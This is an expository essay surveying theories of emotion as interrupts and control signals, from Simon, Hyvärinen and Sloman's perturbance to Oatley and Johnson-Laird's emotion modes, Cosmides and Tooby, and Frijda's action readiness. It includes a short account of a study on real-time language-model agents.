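In *Summary of “Painful Intelligence”*, the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen (2024) restates the theory without assuming that the processor is serial. He says that agents need interrupts because their computational resources are limited. The chapter of his book titled *Emotions and desires as interrupts* adds limited information as a reason. An agent that knew everything and could compute every possible plan might not need emotions, since it would have allowed for the car or the hot oil from the start.

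Hyvärinen also explains that an agent does better to commit to a plan, because planning takes a lot of computation and an agent that reconsidered everything at every moment would jump from plan to plan and finish none of them. But the agent shouldn't stick to the plan whatever happens, so it needs a separate alarm that can interrupt the plan.

In his terms, a *threat* is a prediction that the agent may well end up much worse off than it expected. Fear is an interrupt that a threat may trigger, depending on a further evaluation of how important and urgent the threat is. This is close to the distinction between evaluating a fire and being moved to act by it. The agent can compute the threat and carry on with what it was doing, but fear begins when an alarm reaches the rest of the system and makes it drop its other work.

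Hyvärinen extends the idea beyond danger. He calls physical pain the most fundamental interrupt, although people don't usually classify it as an emotion. A strong desire can also interrupt, as when a shopper sees her favourite chocolate and forgets what she came for. He thinks such a desire is based on *valence*, a quick rating of how good or bad something is, which a neural network can learn to produce without any planning. The interrupt depends on this rating, so evaluation is a necessary part of his theory too. Habits, however, are not interrupts. A man who hums whenever he walks down a certain street doesn't stop what he is doing because of an irresistible urge to hum.

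Any alarm will sometimes go off for nothing. Hyvärinen's example is a burglar alarm. If its designer rewards it only for detecting burglars, it will ring at the slightest hint of one and wake everybody up. If the designer rewards it too much for avoiding false alarms, it will never ring at all. A simple calculation shows why no single setting is right for every situation. Let *p* be the probability that a whiff of smoke means fire, *M* the cost of missing a fire and *F* the cost of stopping for nothing. If stopping for a real fire costs nothing, the robot should stop when

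pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a robot receives a penalty of 99 for missing a fire and 1 for stopping when there is none. It should stop whenever the probability of fire is above 1%. If it is carrying boiling soup and the penalty for a needless stop is 11, the threshold rises to 10%, so a 5% chance of fire should no longer interrupt it. A designer can use this evaluation to set the alarm threshold, but the robot still needs a process that checks for smoke while it is carrying the soup.

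Hyvärinen concludes from this that interrupts can be rational for an agent with limited resources, because they are shortcuts that often lead to better results than a plan that comes too late. He also concludes that they have to reduce the agent's control over its own thinking, since an alarm that people could switch off at will would be useless. Simon left feeling aside, but Hyvärinen suggests that the interrupt system probably uses something like the body's pain signals to get attention, which may be one reason why fear hurts.

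### If the processor is not serial

Simon's first premise looks weaker now than it did in 1967. Hyvärinen describes the brain as billions of neurons working in parallel, each on its own inputs, and he takes seriously the view that no central executive controls them. If that is right, there may be no single program for an alarm to interrupt.

Simon's theory allows some parallel work, since the noticing process may run alongside the current task. But in a highly parallel agent, one part could plan how to deal with the oil while another kept planning the washing-up, so neither would have to stop.

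In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested something like this with language models. They built three video games that keep running while the player thinks. In one, the player steers a growing snake towards apples that soon disappear. The game moved on each time the model had produced a set number of tokens (fragments of words), from 32,000 at the slowest setting to 4,000 at the fastest. If the model hadn't chosen a move by then, the game applied a default one.

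An agent that only planned scored 0.92 out of 1 on average at the slowest setting and 0.05 at the fastest. It kept carrying out plans for a situation that had passed, and in one case steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. An agent that only reacted kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder. The researchers then ran a planning model alongside a reacting model that received the latest state of the game and could read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Together they scored 0.90 at the slowest setting and 0.58 at the fastest.

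The planning agent's collapse supports Simon's premises about deadlines and a changing world. The pair's success counts against the idea that an agent must stop thinking to respond in time, because the planner kept planning throughout. But the snake can turn only one way at each step, so when the reacting model departed from the plan, the plan no longer controlled the snake, even though the planner was still working.

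So part of Simon's argument holds even without a serial processor. An agent that runs many processes in parallel still can't use the same pair of hands to scrub a plate and move a pan at once, so one activity has to give way. The same goes for anything else the agent has only one of, including LeCun's single world-model engine. But while an interrupt in a serial processor stops one program, an interrupt in a parallel one may have to turn many processes towards the same danger, as Hyvärinen's alarm does.

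Simon's argument depends just as much on its premise about the environment. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) explains that developers usually train language models to reason in settings that don't change until the model acts. This works well for coding and most computer use. If nothing can go wrong while an agent is thinking, Simon's argument gives it no reason to be interruptible.

### Emotions, or only interrupts?

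Simon's premises, if all true, imply only that an agent like a person needs interrupts. He concludes that emotions are those interrupts because he observes that the same stimuli tend both to interrupt people and to arouse them. He states the connection more weakly in the paper's opening summary, where the interrupt mechanism has "the properties usually ascribed to emotion", than in its conclusion, where he writes of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion".

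One of Simon's examples counts against the stronger wording. EPAM is a program that simulates people memorising nonsense syllables from a rotating drum. When the drum turns, EPAM notices and stops working on one syllable to attend to the next. It meets both of Simon's requirements in a rudimentary way, but few people would say that it has an emotion each time the drum turns. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) group Simon's theory with those that treat emotions as disturbances that *accompany* interruptions and conflicts between goals, a view that is easier to defend. Sloman later tried to say which interruptions count as emotions.

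The philosopher Dylan Evans (2000), in *Rethinking Emotion*, by contrast, reads Simon as defining emotions as interrupts, and accepts the definition. He therefore counts hunger and pain as emotions, since they interrupt people, and holds that worms have emotions, since they have interrupt mechanisms. He finds no principled way to exclude these cases, and points out that scientific theories often correct the boundaries of everyday words. That reply is reasonable as long as most of what people call emotions turn out to be interrupts.

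Evans wants to keep emotion and cognition apart, so he says that cognition, if it is a distinct kind of process, must be the kind that can't interrupt any other. But thoughts often interrupt people. A woman washing up may suddenly see the answer to a crossword clue and leave the sink to write it down. On Evans's definition, whatever made her stop was an emotion, even though she only solved a clue.

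Premises like Simon's can also lead to a different theory, in which emotions are criteria for evaluation. *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021) argues that no agent can work out by computation alone what sequence of goals to pursue, and that an artificial intelligence at or above the human level would therefore need emotions. Yet the paper also holds that fear generally directs an agent's cognitive resources to the danger, which is much of what Simon wanted an interrupt to do.

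Hyvärinen treats interruption as one part of emotion, along with expression, bodily changes, behaviour and feeling, which avoids the problem of definition. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes a model in which an agent learns to change the priority of competing goals according to its state. It likewise presents this as one function of emotion, and says the model isn't meant to reproduce appraisal, bodily responses, action tendencies or experience.

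## When does an interruption become an emotion?

A doorbell can interrupt a man carrying soup, and a turning drum can interrupt EPAM, without any sign of emotion, so an emotion must involve more than an interruption. Sloman looked for the difference in the kind of mind being interrupted and in how much control it has over its own attention.

Sloman and Monica Croucher set out an early version of this account in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They described emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. Fulfilling or violating one motive, even in imagination, can disturb the processes that other motives have started. They concluded that understanding emotions requires studying the *architecture* of a whole mind, meaning its parts and how they affect one another.

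Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, contrasts this approach with a common shortcut. A programmer writes a component labelled "emotion", which tests for certain conditions and then sets a variable called "angry" or "frightened". Sloman himself wrote such a shallow program, with simulated robots that could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and used it to teach programming. He doesn't object to using these programs in classrooms or games, but he doesn't think they are plausible models of emotion in people or animals.

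He prefers to start with an architecture, work out what states it can get into, and only then decide which of them to call emotions. Chemists similarly stopped defining salt by its look and taste and began defining it by its atoms. Once the definition is in place, whether a given animal or machine is in such a state is a question of fact, though the answer may be hard to find.

### Three layers and an alarm

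Sloman and his colleagues at the University of Birmingham proposed an architecture of the human mind, called H-CogAff, with three layers that all run at the same time.

In the *reactive* layer, which evolved first, a detected condition immediately triggers a response. The response can be internal and can trigger further responses, so a reactive system can be very capable. Sloman thinks termites build their mounds, including the air conditioning and nursery chambers, by reactions alone.

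The *deliberative* layer can do "what if" reasoning, which means representing situations that don't exist yet, comparing them and choosing between them. It needs a store of general knowledge and a reusable short-term memory, and it can handle only a few matters at once.

The third layer, *meta-management*, monitors, evaluates and partly controls the agent's own thinking. The man with the soup uses it if he notices that he has spent too long choosing between two places to put the bowl and makes himself pick one. Sloman credits the idea to Luc Beaudoin, who worked out some of its requirements in his doctoral thesis. No layer completely controls the others.

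Deliberation can be too slow when, for example, a pan catches fire. Sloman therefore adds a global *alarm* mechanism, which receives input from all over the architecture and can send control signals to many parts of it at once. It matches patterns without reasoning, so it is fast but, in his word, "stupid". An orange towel flapping at the edge of the man's vision might stop him as abruptly as a flame would. Training can improve the alarm, but it will still make some mistakes.

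Sloman lists the amygdala among the brain's alarm mechanisms, along with the brainstem and some spinal reflexes. LeCun compares the amygdala to his intrinsic cost. The two descriptions are compatible, since one structure could both rate a danger and broadcast an alarm about it, but LeCun's comparison covers only the rating.

Thoughts can set off alarms too. Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020), in *Mental Perturbance*, distinguish alarms that start in perception, as at the sight of an angry glare, from those that start in deliberation, as when someone suddenly realises a plan could have a disastrous side effect. They assume that an alarm can also change how a person thinks, for example by making deliberation more careful or less abstract.

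### Getting past the attention filter

Most things that compete for a person's attention are *motives* rather than alarms. A motive specifies something to bring about, prevent or keep going. Reactive mechanisms produce motives all the time, whatever the deliberative layer is doing, and that layer couldn't consider them all. Sloman therefore places an *attention filter* in front of it. A motive reaches deliberation only if its *insistence*, its power to get through, exceeds the filter's threshold.

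The threshold varies with the situation. Suppose a ringing telephone produces a motive with an insistence of 5. If the threshold is 3 while a man is carrying soup, he will think about answering. If it rises to 8 while he is smothering a fire, the same ring won't get his attention, and he may later say that he never heard it. Beaudoin and his co-authors give the example of a hungry agent that comes across a rare source of food while under attack. The motive to go and eat may never enter its deliberation.

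Insistence is a rough estimate of how important and urgent a motive is. It has to be rough because a careful estimate would use up the capacity for deliberation that the filter is meant to protect. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) define importance and urgency more carefully in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*.

The *importance* of a goal is how much it matters, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A goal that serves a very important end may not be very important itself if there are other ways to reach that end.

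*Urgency* relates time to costs and benefits. At a quarter to five, the goal of catching the five o'clock train has a *terminal* urgency of fifteen minutes, because after that it will be too late. A student who loses 5 points for each day a paper is late faces *gradual* urgency. Urgency doesn't always increase with time. For example, the best time to plant seeds comes round every year.

Because insistence is only an estimate, it can come apart from both:

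| Motive | Important? | Urgent? | Insistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting out a kitchen fire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saving for old age | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Seeing the end of a dull television quiz | No | Yes | Seldom |
| Taking a vital tablet at one o'clock | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Going over a tune that is stuck in one's head | No | No | Yes |

The last case comes from Beaudoin and his co-authors, who say that at the extreme a motive could be insistent with no importance or urgency. The tablet shows the opposite failure, in which a motive can matter a great deal and be due in five minutes without coming to mind, which is why people set alarm clocks for such things.

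Beaudoin and Sloman also deny that importance can always be expressed as a number. One goal may be good for a person's health and another for her friendships, with no common scale for comparing them. They argue that a common scale would make her preferences *transitive*, meaning that whenever she preferred A to B and B to C, she would also prefer A to C. They take it as a fact that people's preferences sometimes aren't transitive. LeCun's cost module would put both goals on one scale by design. A defender of the single scale could reply that inconsistent preferences are mistakes in using it, so the argument isn't conclusive.

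### A nursemaid for robot babies

To test these ideas, Beaudoin and Sloman proposed a simulated nursery in which a robot nursemaid looks after robot babies. The babies can fall into ditches, run out of battery charge or become ill, and overcrowding makes them hit one another. The nursemaid cannot move and works through simple robots called nannies, which patrol the play areas, report problems and carry babies about. The nannies use simple rules to calculate the intensity of each report, which serves as the basis for insistence. For example, the closer a baby is to a ditch, the more intense the report.

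In a sample episode, the nursemaid has to deal with three signals:

| Time | Problem | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Area 2 contains four babies, one more than is safe | 3 |
| 14 | A baby's battery is low | 4 |
| 16 | One of the older babies is missing | 5 |

The nursemaid first tells a nanny to carry a baby out of area 2. It then starts thinking about a low battery, but is interrupted when it infers that the older baby is missing. It asks every nanny what it can see, and plans to send a search party if the baby isn't found soon. Then it returns to the battery problem, ordering one nanny to take the baby that needs charging to the recharge point in area 4 and another to move a different baby out of that area to prevent a new crowd. While doing this, it fails to notice that another baby's battery is low. The older baby is still missing, so it sends a nanny to the one section it hasn't monitored.

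This agent meets both of Simon's requirements, but it would be odd to call it worried, because once it postponed the search, the search stayed postponed until the time came.

Suppose instead that each time the nursemaid returned to the battery, the thought of the missing baby interrupted it again, even though the nursemaid had already done all it could and had decided to wait. Its own motive would then be undermining its decision. Beaudoin later called this *perturbance*, a partial or total loss of control of attention caused by motives that keep getting through the filter.

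An interruption doesn't become an emotion just because the goal at stake is important. Beaudoin and Sloman point out that people often turn to something else when a plan's prospects change, and that few of these moments are emotional. People can replan "coldly" even for goals that matter to them very much. A surgeon who changes her approach halfway through an operation may be doing this.

Interruptions can happen without emotion, and a person can also have an emotion while it isn't interrupting anything. Beaudoin and Sloman adopt a theory from a 1987 paper by Sloman, in which an emotional state is a *disposition* of certain thoughts and motives to get through the filter. A man in love may spend an hour on a task so demanding that no thought of the other person reaches him. He is still in love during that hour, because the thoughts would come if the filter's threshold dropped.

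Beaudoin was still programming the nursemaid when the proposal appeared. Six years later, in *MINDER1*, Wright and Sloman (1997) described a working agent that implemented part of the architecture for motives and attention in a simulated, changing world. They showed that perturbance can emerge from interactions among the agent's parts. This makes the idea more credible as engineering, but it doesn't establish that human emotions arise in the same way.

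### Primary, secondary and tertiary emotions

Sloman later widened his use of the word "emotion" to cover three classes, each of which depends on a different layer.

*Primary emotions* need only the reactive layer and its global alarm. Sloman's examples are being startled, frozen with terror or sexually aroused. Insects may have this architecture, so they may be capable of something like primary emotions.

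*Secondary emotions* need the deliberative layer as well, because they concern what might happen or might have happened. A person can be apprehensive about a risky plan only if he can represent its possible outcomes, and relieved only if he can represent the bad outcome he escaped.

*Tertiary emotions* is Sloman's newer name for perturbances, which include infatuation, humiliation and thrilled anticipation. They need meta-management because, as Sloman puts it, "you cannot lose what you have not got". A moving object may capture a frog's gaze, but if the frog cannot direct its own attention, it loses no control. Sloman thinks the same may be true of newborn babies and of people with some kinds of brain damage.

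The man in the kitchen could go through all three. The sight of the flames sets off an alarm, and he freezes for an instant. Then he sees how close the curtains are and becomes afraid of what will happen if they catch. That night, the fire is out and the kitchen is clean. He wants to sleep and has told himself several times that there is nothing more to do, but he keeps going over how the pan came to be left on the heat.

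The classes also explain why similar behaviour can come from different states. A fly may escape a descending hand by an inherited reflex, while a person may understand a threat and decide to run. Both may seem afraid, but on Sloman's view the two escapes differ in many ways, and the word "fear" may fit one much better than the other.

Sloman calls his own division of emotions "somewhat superficial", partly because it leaves out how emotions develop over time. A flash of embarrassment passes in seconds, while jealousy can gradually affect more of a person's life. He also thinks the division explains why theories of emotion disagree, because each describes the class its author had in mind. If so, one theory need not cover both Simon's startled animals and a widow in mourning.

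### Grief

The theory has been applied most fully to grief. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) asked what kind of architecture would produce the experiences that mourners report.

In their explanation, two people who share their lives each build up an *attachment structure* long before one of them dies. Beaudoin describes it in a later essay, *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?*, as a widely distributed set of preferences, expectations, plans and mechanisms that generate motives, all concerned with the other person. For example, a wife who reads something funny in the newspaper wants to tell her husband, and she lays the table for two without thinking.

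The news of his death changes her beliefs at once, but this structure remains and keeps producing motives about him. These motives are highly insistent because he mattered so much to her, and many of them can no longer be satisfied. They get through the filter one after another and overload a deliberative layer that can handle only a few things at once. She may decide to think about her tax return instead, but her meta-management can't keep her attention on it.

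The structure has to be dismantled before this stops. According to Beaudoin and his co-authors, that takes a great deal of relearning, which requires going over the loss again and again and can prolong the perturbance. This would explain why grief lasts so long and why a firm decision to stop grieving doesn't end it.

In his *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, Dan Lloyd recalls watching his one-year-old daughter open and close a cabinet door while he was writing about the paper and thinking about the reports of loss. He imagined losing someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and could think no further about the paper. He offers this as an example of what the paper calls a perturbance. Whether it was one depends on what would have happened if he had tried to get back to work, which he could hardly have known. If he could have done so easily, the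 episode was an ordinary interruption accompanied by tenderness, and the theory would have to explain its emotional character in some other way.

The grief analysis interprets familiar experiences and is not an experiment. Wright and his colleagues don't claim that their architecture is part of the causal structure of the human mind, only that it is an early step towards a deeper one. The analysis's strength is that one set of mechanisms accounts for the intrusions, the failed efforts to control them and the length of mourning.

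### Desire-like states and a general definition

None of this explains how emotions relate to pains and preferences, which LeCun also classes as emotions. Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz address that question in *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005).

They call a state *desire-like* if its function is to get the system to preserve or change something, either in the world or in the system itself. A *belief-like* state has the function of supplying information that desire-like states can use. Desire-like states include preferences, evaluations, pains, pleasures and goals, and most of them are not emotions. For example, Sloman observed in 2001 that a person can feel the pain of a pin-prick and be totally unconcerned about it.

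For emotion they give a general definition. The system must have a part with the biological function of watching for "abnormal" states and reacting to them. The system is in an emotional state when this part has registered something and meets one of two conditions:

1. It is actually interrupting, preventing, disturbing or modulating one or more processes that began, or would have begun, independently of the detection.
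2. It is disposed to do so under certain conditions, but a filter or a priority mechanism is holding it back for now.

The first condition covers the man who freezes at the sight of the flames, and the second covers the lover absorbed in his work. An evaluation alone meets neither condition, however extreme it is. If a robot assigns a burning kitchen a cost of 1,000 but nothing in the robot stops, changes or becomes disposed to change as a result, it has no emotion about the fire by this definition. It may not even have a desire-like state, since the cost would have no role in getting it to act.

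The definition is wider than Simon's theory because it doesn't require an interruption. A part that modulates a process, for example by making the man walk more carefully, also qualifies. But the definition is narrower in another way, because the part must detect abnormal states. EPAM's turning drum is a routine part of its task, which is some reason to exclude it.

But what this definition counts as an emotion depends on how we read "abnormal". If a ringing doorbell is abnormal, then going to the door is an emotional episode. The phrase "biological function" also fits animals better than robots. To apply the definition to a machine, we have to use the purpose that a designer or a learning process gave the detector in place of one given by evolution.

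### Emotion without an emotion module

LeCun locates machine emotions in two parts of his design, the intrinsic cost and the critic. In Sloman's architecture, perturbance can happen when the parts that generate motives, estimate their insistence, filter them and manage thought all work together under pressure, but no part exists to produce it. Sloman summarised the argument around 1990, writing that the mechanisms needed by an agent of the kind Simon described can "incidentally" generate emotional states. He added that *feeling* the emotions takes further mechanisms for self-monitoring.

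He compares this with *thrashing*, which happens when a computer runs too many programs at once and spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Thrashing is an unintended side effect of an operating system's useful ability to run several programs together, and it occurs when there isn't enough memory to support them.

The comparison is also his reply to the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described patients whose frontal lobe damage took away some kinds of emotion and also ruined their ability to manage their lives. He concluded that intelligence requires emotions, and many others have since repeated the claim.

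Sloman calls the reasoning fallacious. The damage may have disabled mechanisms that control attention, which both tertiary emotions and the sensible management of one's thoughts depend on. The patients would then lose both, even if the emotions contributed nothing to the management. Similarly, damage that left a computer able to run only one program at a time would end both the thrashing and the benefits of running several, but it wouldn't follow that computers need to thrash. With more memory and a faster processor, a computer thrashes less and does more work. Sloman thinks that people too can learn to avoid emotions, and that their lives often go better when they do.

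This reply offers a second possible explanation for the effects of the brain damage, but doesn't show that this explanation is right. A patient who lost the emotions, kept full control of his attention and still managed his life badly would be evidence for Damasio.

The reply also works better for some emotions than for others. Sloman accepts that many emotions, such as sexual passion or aggression in defence of a nest, have an important biological role, and a fast alarm is useful to an animal that would otherwise think too slowly. But, like Hyvärinen, he traces this usefulness to the limits of the slower systems. He also accepts that intelligent problem-solving often needs quick pattern recognition to decide which possibilities to explore, since there are too many to examine, but this can happen without generating any emotion.

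### What perturbance leaves out

*Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"* (1996), by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli, is a sympathetic but critical response to the grief paper. They praise its account of how thoughts of the dead person intrude, how mourners reject beliefs that are too painful, and how mourners form motives about controlling their grief. They also note that rival architectures for autonomous agents were more fully formalised and implemented at the time.

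Castelfranchi and Miceli object mainly to the concept of perturbance itself. If the term refers only to a disturbance of attention, they consider it too limited to explain human emotions and their role in people's lives. Treating grief as the standard example of lost control may also distort the picture of grief. They write in their abstract that the analysis confines grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglects its other possible affective and motivational functions.

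Suppose two widowers lose control of their attention equally often, one out of longing and the other out of guilt. Perturbance alone doesn't distinguish their emotions. The architecture could, because the first man's intruding motives are about having his wife back and the second man's are about making amends to her. But then the content of the motives explains the emotion as much as the loss of control does, which is close to what Castelfranchi and Miceli wanted the theory to include.

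In *Response to the Commentaries*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) replied that they meant "information processing" in a richer sense, the sense engineers use when writing software to control an aircraft. They claimed that, within a suitable architecture, information-processing states can have all the causal powers that states like pain and pleasure require. They conceded that this is not obvious and deferred defending it. They did not address the complaint about grief's other functions in their short reply.

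Beaudoin and his co-authors returned to perturbance in 2020 but no longer offered it as a definition of emotion. A survey of 34 emotion researchers had found a wide variety of definitions, and Beaudoin and his co-authors preferred using a technical term to joining the dispute. For the same reason, they replaced "tertiary emotion" with "perturbance" and "primary emotion" with "alarm".

The 2020 version also ties emotion less closely to interruption. More goes on in parallel than in Simon's theory, and an insistent motive may take up only part of a person's capacity. For example, a woman waiting for a medical result can keep working on a report all afternoon without interruption, but her concern about the result may make her write more slowly and check everything twice.

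Their main new example is *limerence*, the early, infatuated phase of romantic love. Limerence researchers generally treat intrusive thinking about the loved person as part of its definition, and one diarist they quote complains that "every thought winds back to you". In their account, limerence builds an attachment structure, while grief dismantles one. Either can last for months without being an illness, which is a problem for theories that limit emotions to a few hours.

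The term "perturbance" also covers worry, obsession, craving and a tune stuck in one's head. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, Beaudoin extends it to art, suggesting that repetition in music and poetry holds attention by keeping an expectation active without resolving it. This is only a suggestion so far, but it would fill a gap in Simon's theory, since he had set aside intense responses to music because they interrupt nothing.

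A concept this broad describes a real feature of many emotions, but it can't distinguish them from everything else. Most people would say that the widow is in an emotional state and the man with a tune in his head is not, although both have lost some control of their attention. The difference seems to be how much the intruding matter means to the person, which involves evaluation. Beaudoin and his co-authors allow for this, since they define the states that produce motives as including a positive or negative evaluation of something.

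It is also hard to confirm that people have this architecture. Sloman admits that infinitely many designs could produce any observed behaviour, so he relies on other constraints, such as whether the design could have evolved and whether neurons could run it. But researchers could test for perturbance fairly directly by asking people to put a subject out of their minds for ten minutes and counting how often it comes back. If insistence is separate from importance, some subjects that people rate as trivial should return more often than others they rate as vital.

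## What changes throughout an agent when an emotion takes hold?

Perturbance concerns attention, but fear also changes a person's heart, muscles, memory and perception within about a second. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, the psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) proposed how one event could change so many things at once.

### Signals with and without content

They picture the mind as a collection of modules, each a largely self-contained processor with its own goal. Independent modules can interfere with each other. For example, two modules might each need the other's output before starting, so neither would ever start. One remedy is a hierarchy, in which a processor at the top calls on the ones below it, much as an operating system runs programs.

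The top processor sends instructions as *propositional* signals, which have internal structure and stand for something. For example, "The pan on the left is on fire" identifies a particular pan and what is wrong with it. Planning with such signals is slow and prone to mistakes, which is a serious drawback in an emergency such as a fire.

Emotions depend on a cruder signal that evolved earlier. It has no internal structure and represents nothing. Like a hormone, it spreads through the whole system, switching some modules on and others off until the system settles into an *emotion mode*.

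Suppose a woman is watching television alone at home and hears a door open. The fright interrupts her viewing and puts her whole mind into a mode of readiness to escape. The interruption is over in a moment, but she stays wary for a while, even if she hears nothing more. An emotion mode therefore lets one priority replace another, which is all that Simon's argument requires, and also keeps the new priority in place until the person satisfies it or gives it up.

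The mode by itself only prepares the woman for action. In adults, a full emotion usually also includes a conscious evaluation of what has happened, which depends on propositional signals. Oatley and Johnson-Laird give the example of a speaker who leans forward and talks loudly but doesn't feel angry until somebody asks why he is angry.

### Five turning points in a plan

An emotion mode begins at a significant *juncture*, or turning point, in a plan. Oatley and Johnson-Laird list five, each with the transition that the emotion brings about:

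| Emotion | Juncture in the current plan | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | The person is achieving subgoals | Continue with the plan, changing it where necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan fails, or the person loses an active goal | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's self-preservation | Stop and watch the surroundings closely, or escape |
| Anger | Something frustrates an active plan | Try harder, or attack |
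| Disgust | Something violates a goal concerned with taste | Reject the substance, or withdraw |

A juncture is typically a point where the evaluation of a plan's likely success changes, whether or not the person is aware of it. Evaluation is therefore essential in this theory because it triggers the emotion, while the emotion's further effects come from the global signal and the mode it produces.

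The trigger is a *change* in the evaluation. If a robot's plan has had a high total cost of 30 all day, there is no juncture, but a jump from 3 to 30 would be one. The size of the jump doesn't determine the right transition, however. A jammed door and a burning pan might both raise the cost of carrying soup from 3 to 30, but according to the table, the robot should try harder in the first case and stop in the second. Something in the agent therefore has to register the kind of trouble it is in.

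Happiness doesn't interrupt what an agent is doing. An experienced programmer who finds a bug can usually see what sort of repair it needs, so she stays happily absorbed in the work and patches the program. A novice with the same bug may not know whether he has been stupid, whether his next command will make things worse, or whether learning to program is worth the effort. The local difficulty has become a global one for him, and he switches to anxiety or anger.

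Oatley and Johnson-Laird also use modes to explain how emotions narrow an animal's behaviour without fixing it. In an insect, a particular cue sets off a particular action, whereas in a mammal, a mode brings up a small set of goals and plans from which the animal still has to choose. They suggest that fear evolved in animals that had to choose between ways to escape, such as freezing or fleeing.

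On this account, an emotion's intensity is how much of the system has entered the mode and how firmly it is locked there. The modes tend to inhibit one another, though a person may swing between two.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird chose these five emotions largely because people in different cultures recognise their facial expressions, and they expected later evidence to change the list. Recognisable faces are weak evidence for global signals, since several separate processes could together produce a frightened face. The theory's account of how modes start and persist doesn't depend on there being exactly five.

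### Programs that run other programs

The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, also describe a mind made up of many specialised programs, but they emphasise the conflicts between them. Sleeping and running from a lion require opposite states of the heart, the muscles and the senses. An animal whose sleep program switched on while a lion was stalking it would probably die. They argue that natural selection therefore produced emotions as *superordinate* programs, which shut down some programs, start others and adjust the settings of the rest.

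Their main example is a person alone at night who picks up signs that someone or something may be stalking her. A detector responds to the signs, and the fear program then changes ten things:

1. *Perception and attention.* She hears creaks and rustles that she would normally miss, and needs less evidence to treat one as a footstep.
2. *Goals.* Safety comes first. Hunger, thirst and pain fade, and she stops thinking about tomorrow.
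3. *Information-gathering.* She wants to know where her baby is and who could protect her.
4. *Concepts.* She sorts places into "dangerous" and "safe", and a hallway closet becomes a hiding place.
5. *Memory.* She tries to recall where she saw a tree that she could climb.
6. *Communication.* She may cry out, or be unable to speak.
7. *Inference.* If the stalker is a lion, she works out from its gaze whether it has seen her.
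8. *Learning.* If the attack comes, it may leave her with fears that last for the rest of her life.
9. *Physiology.* Blood leaves her digestive system, and her heart speeds up or slows down, depending on whether she needs to run or keep still.
10. *Rules for action.* She becomes readier to hide, flee, defend herself or freeze.

The first change causes more false alarms. If she used to react to a sound only when she was fairly sure it was a footstep, and now reacts at the slightest suspicion, she will miss fewer stalkers but mistake more squirrels for them. Hyvärinen's burglar alarm involves the same trade-off, but here the emotion itself lowers the threshold.

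Cosmides and Tooby define fear by this whole configuration rather than by any one part of it. They also leave conscious feeling out of the definition, because people often act as if they have an emotion while denying that they feel it. The everyday word "fear" may cover several programs, each with its own pattern of changes.

On this evolutionary account, only some problems would have produced an emotion program. The situation must have recurred over many generations, with recognisable signs and serious consequences for mistakes, and the mind's specialised programs must have been unable to handle it without coordination. The resulting program helped our ancestors on average, but it may fail on any one occasion and may suit modern life badly.

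Their list of ten changes is an illustration, and no single experiment measured them all together. Separate research supports some of them, such as the effect of fear on learning, but the idea that one program produces them all is inferred from what would have helped our ancestors survive. *The Emergence of Emotion* proposes that fear could instead be a stable, coordinated brain state that most people discover for themselves as they meet threats and learn to escape them, without inheriting a program for it.

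### Appraisal, readiness and precedence

Frijda's study of emotion began with faces. Around 1948, as a student in Amsterdam, he filmed two fellow students while surprising them with things like fresh strawberries and a firecracker, then asked other people what the films showed. As he recalled in *Nico Frijda* (2014), an interview with Scarantino, the viewers hardly ever used emotion words and instead described what the person was doing, such as pulling back or taking an interest. He concluded that a face mainly shows how a person is relating to something, and this led to his idea of action readiness.

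In Frijda's theory, an emotion starts with an *appraisal*, which gives an event personal meaning. The person mainly assesses whether the event helps or harms one of her *concerns*, meaning anything she cares about, from staying alive to being fair. She also assesses whether she can cope and who or what caused the event. The appraisal takes a fraction of a second and is largely automatic. Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, say that unless a concern is at stake, readiness doesn't change and no emotion occurs.

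*Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a survey of emotion theories for designers of video-game characters, describes what happens next. The system works out what the person can do about the event and whether to interrupt her current behaviour. It then proposes a change in action readiness, which competes for control and sets off changes in her body and behaviour. Some steps can be skipped or happen in a different order.

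In *action readiness*, the nerves and muscles that would carry out an action become partly active, though not enough to produce movement. This prepares the person to change their relation to something, and many different actions might achieve that change. In fear, the change is greater distance or protection from a danger, so a frightened person might run, hide behind a wall or throw a chair in an attacker's path.

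This readiness gets its force from *control precedence*, its tendency to interrupt other activities, resist interruption, resume after obstacles and take over attention. An angry man may go on reproaching someone who has already apologised. When people rate a past emotional episode, those who report more of these features also report a more intense emotion. This fits the theory, although both ratings come from the same person's memory. Precedence comes in degrees, so even a slight annoyance can have a little of it.

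Readiness differs from a reflex because an appraisal and a motive come between the event and the action. *Emotion in Action* (Ridderinkhof, 2017) describes a hard-wired or overlearned response as going straight from stimulus to action. A skilled driver's foot may move to the brake this way. A frightened driver is ready to avoid a crash, and might brake, swerve or shout.

An action tendency differs from an intention because the person doesn't have to represent a goal. A woman who intends to catch a train has a future state in mind and works towards it, but a man who recoils from a snarling dog needs only the dog in front of him to guide what he does until he has finished. Den Uyl and Frijda made a related distinction in *Mood, Emotion and Action* in the 1980s. An ordinary plan aims at an anticipated state, while a tendency to attack aims to change the present situation without specifying how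 much harm would be enough. By this test, a robot arm that works towards a picture of its goal has a plan but no action tendency.

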